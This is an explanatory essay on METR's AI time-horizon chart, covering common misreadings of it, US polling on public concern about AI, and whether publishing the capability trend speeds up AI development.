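METR's "time horizon" measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The most common mistake, which the wording makes easy, is to take it for the time an AI can keep running. In February 2026, for example, Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* told readers that the chart shows how long an AI can work before it gets lost, gets stuck or needs help.

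Another mistake is to treat a 50% success rate as reliable. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours, but the 80% horizon was just over one hour. As noted in the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an agent that succeeds half the time can be extremely useful if a person checks each result and keeps the good ones, but a business that sends results straight to customers may need a success rate of 95% to 99.9%.

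The 50% success rate applies only to tasks as long as the model's time horizon, and most office tasks are much shorter than 12 hours. On METR's tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time, which is still too unreliable for some uses. Sceptics sometimes treat 50% as a general success rate and so underestimate the models. Sky News, for example, remarked that a business run by an AI that completes tasks half the time wouldn't last long.

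The largest error is to apply a software result to all work. Marcus complained in 2025 that social media posts did this, and that none he had seen considered that the result might not generalize. According to Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of nearly two hours on METR's software tasks, but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

In a post on the chart, Todd accepted that most valuable work is ill-defined and depends on other people. Even getting a shelf put up involves choosing a design, agreeing a price and checking the result, and he thought AI was very bad at all of these. But he took the trend as a sign that this would soon change as agents became able to handle longer projects. METR's data can't confirm that, because none of the tasks in its original suite involve working with a person over several exchanges. Kwa wrote that it isn't clear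 whether a three-year horizon would mean an AI that can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one that can do the whole job alone.

METR has tried to correct all three mistakes, first in Kwa's note and then on the results page it launched in February 2026. METR's Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways.

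These explanations have had limited success. In his April article, Roose warns readers that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace. But he also writes that METR wanted to know how long agents could work before getting stuck, and that the chart shows the length of task they complete "reliably". Those are two of the three mistakes, and Roose made them after spending an afternoon at METR's office, so people who saw only a screenshot of the chart probably did no better.

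### Attention is not public opinion

Polls of the general public show no jump that matches the chart's fame. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share who are more concerned:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
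| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared and before METR had published any time horizons. From GPT-4 in 2023 to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours, or about eight doublings, while the share of concerned Americans stayed where it was. ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, seems a more likely cause of the rise in concern than any benchmark.

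Overall concern has held steady, but it has risen among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, a majority for the first time. The share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%, and among those under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. People's expectations do change, then, although Menon and Zhang's participants barely changed theirs after reading a date. These polls can't show whether young people were reacting to AI's measured abilities, the job market or the news.

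Pew's latest figure is from June, and attitudes may have changed since. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In October, Fortune reported on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

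Fears of AI itself are widespread too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. But Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found the same ranking. METR's chart measures what AI can do on its own, so it relates most directly to the fear of AI itself, the smaller of the two.

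Worrying about AI is also different from treating it as a priority. In spring 2026, freesystems pointed out in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that AI was not yet among Americans' 20 most important issues, despite a year of constant news about it. In January, a survey by the research firm Blue Rose had found that AI was the issue rising fastest in importance.

The chart may still affect those who see it. If 5% of adults had seen it and a fifth of them had become newly concerned as a result, the national figure would rise by one percentage point, too little for Pew to detect with 3,488 respondents. The polls show that publishing time horizons has not alarmed the public at large, but they don't show whether it could.

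### Does publishing the trend drive the race?

Some people in AI safety argue that if the chart mainly influences investors and AI companies, publishing it could speed up AI development without doing much to inform anyone else. They compare the chart to Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Moore said in 2000 that the prediction had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace and invested accordingly.

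Roose writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR and called agents' performance on long tasks the exponential trend to bet on. They extrapolated from METR's seven-month doubling time to predict that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, that prediction now looks too cautious, since public models were probably already close to that level in November 2026.

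The timing suggests that publishing the measurements did not greatly speed up AI progress. The trend goes back to 2019, and models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were on it before METR published the chart in March 2025. The faster doubling began in 2024, and the pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 was no faster than the one METR had already measured for models released since 2024. If publication had led companies to move much faster, the doubling time should have become clearly shorter afterwards. Progress might have slowed without publication, but nothing in the data suggests this.

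OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, which probably influenced investors more than METR's results did. Unlike Gordon Moore, METR doesn't make the product whose progress it measures, though AI companies give it free computing credits for testing their models.

Measurement also helps people who want to slow AI down or make it safer. Anthropic's promise of stronger security depends on how much AI has sped up the company's research, and METR's independent calculation showed that a public report had understated that speedup. Without outside measurements, the companies would still know roughly how capable their models were, but governments and the public would know less.

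A more plausible harm is that the chart influences which skills companies improve. Kwa notes that developers can turn any task a computer can score into training material, so they could raise their models' time horizons by training on work that resembles METR's tasks without making the models equally good at other work. Models' weak results on tasks that need judgement are consistent with this. But developers would have favoured coding and mathematics anyway, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer.
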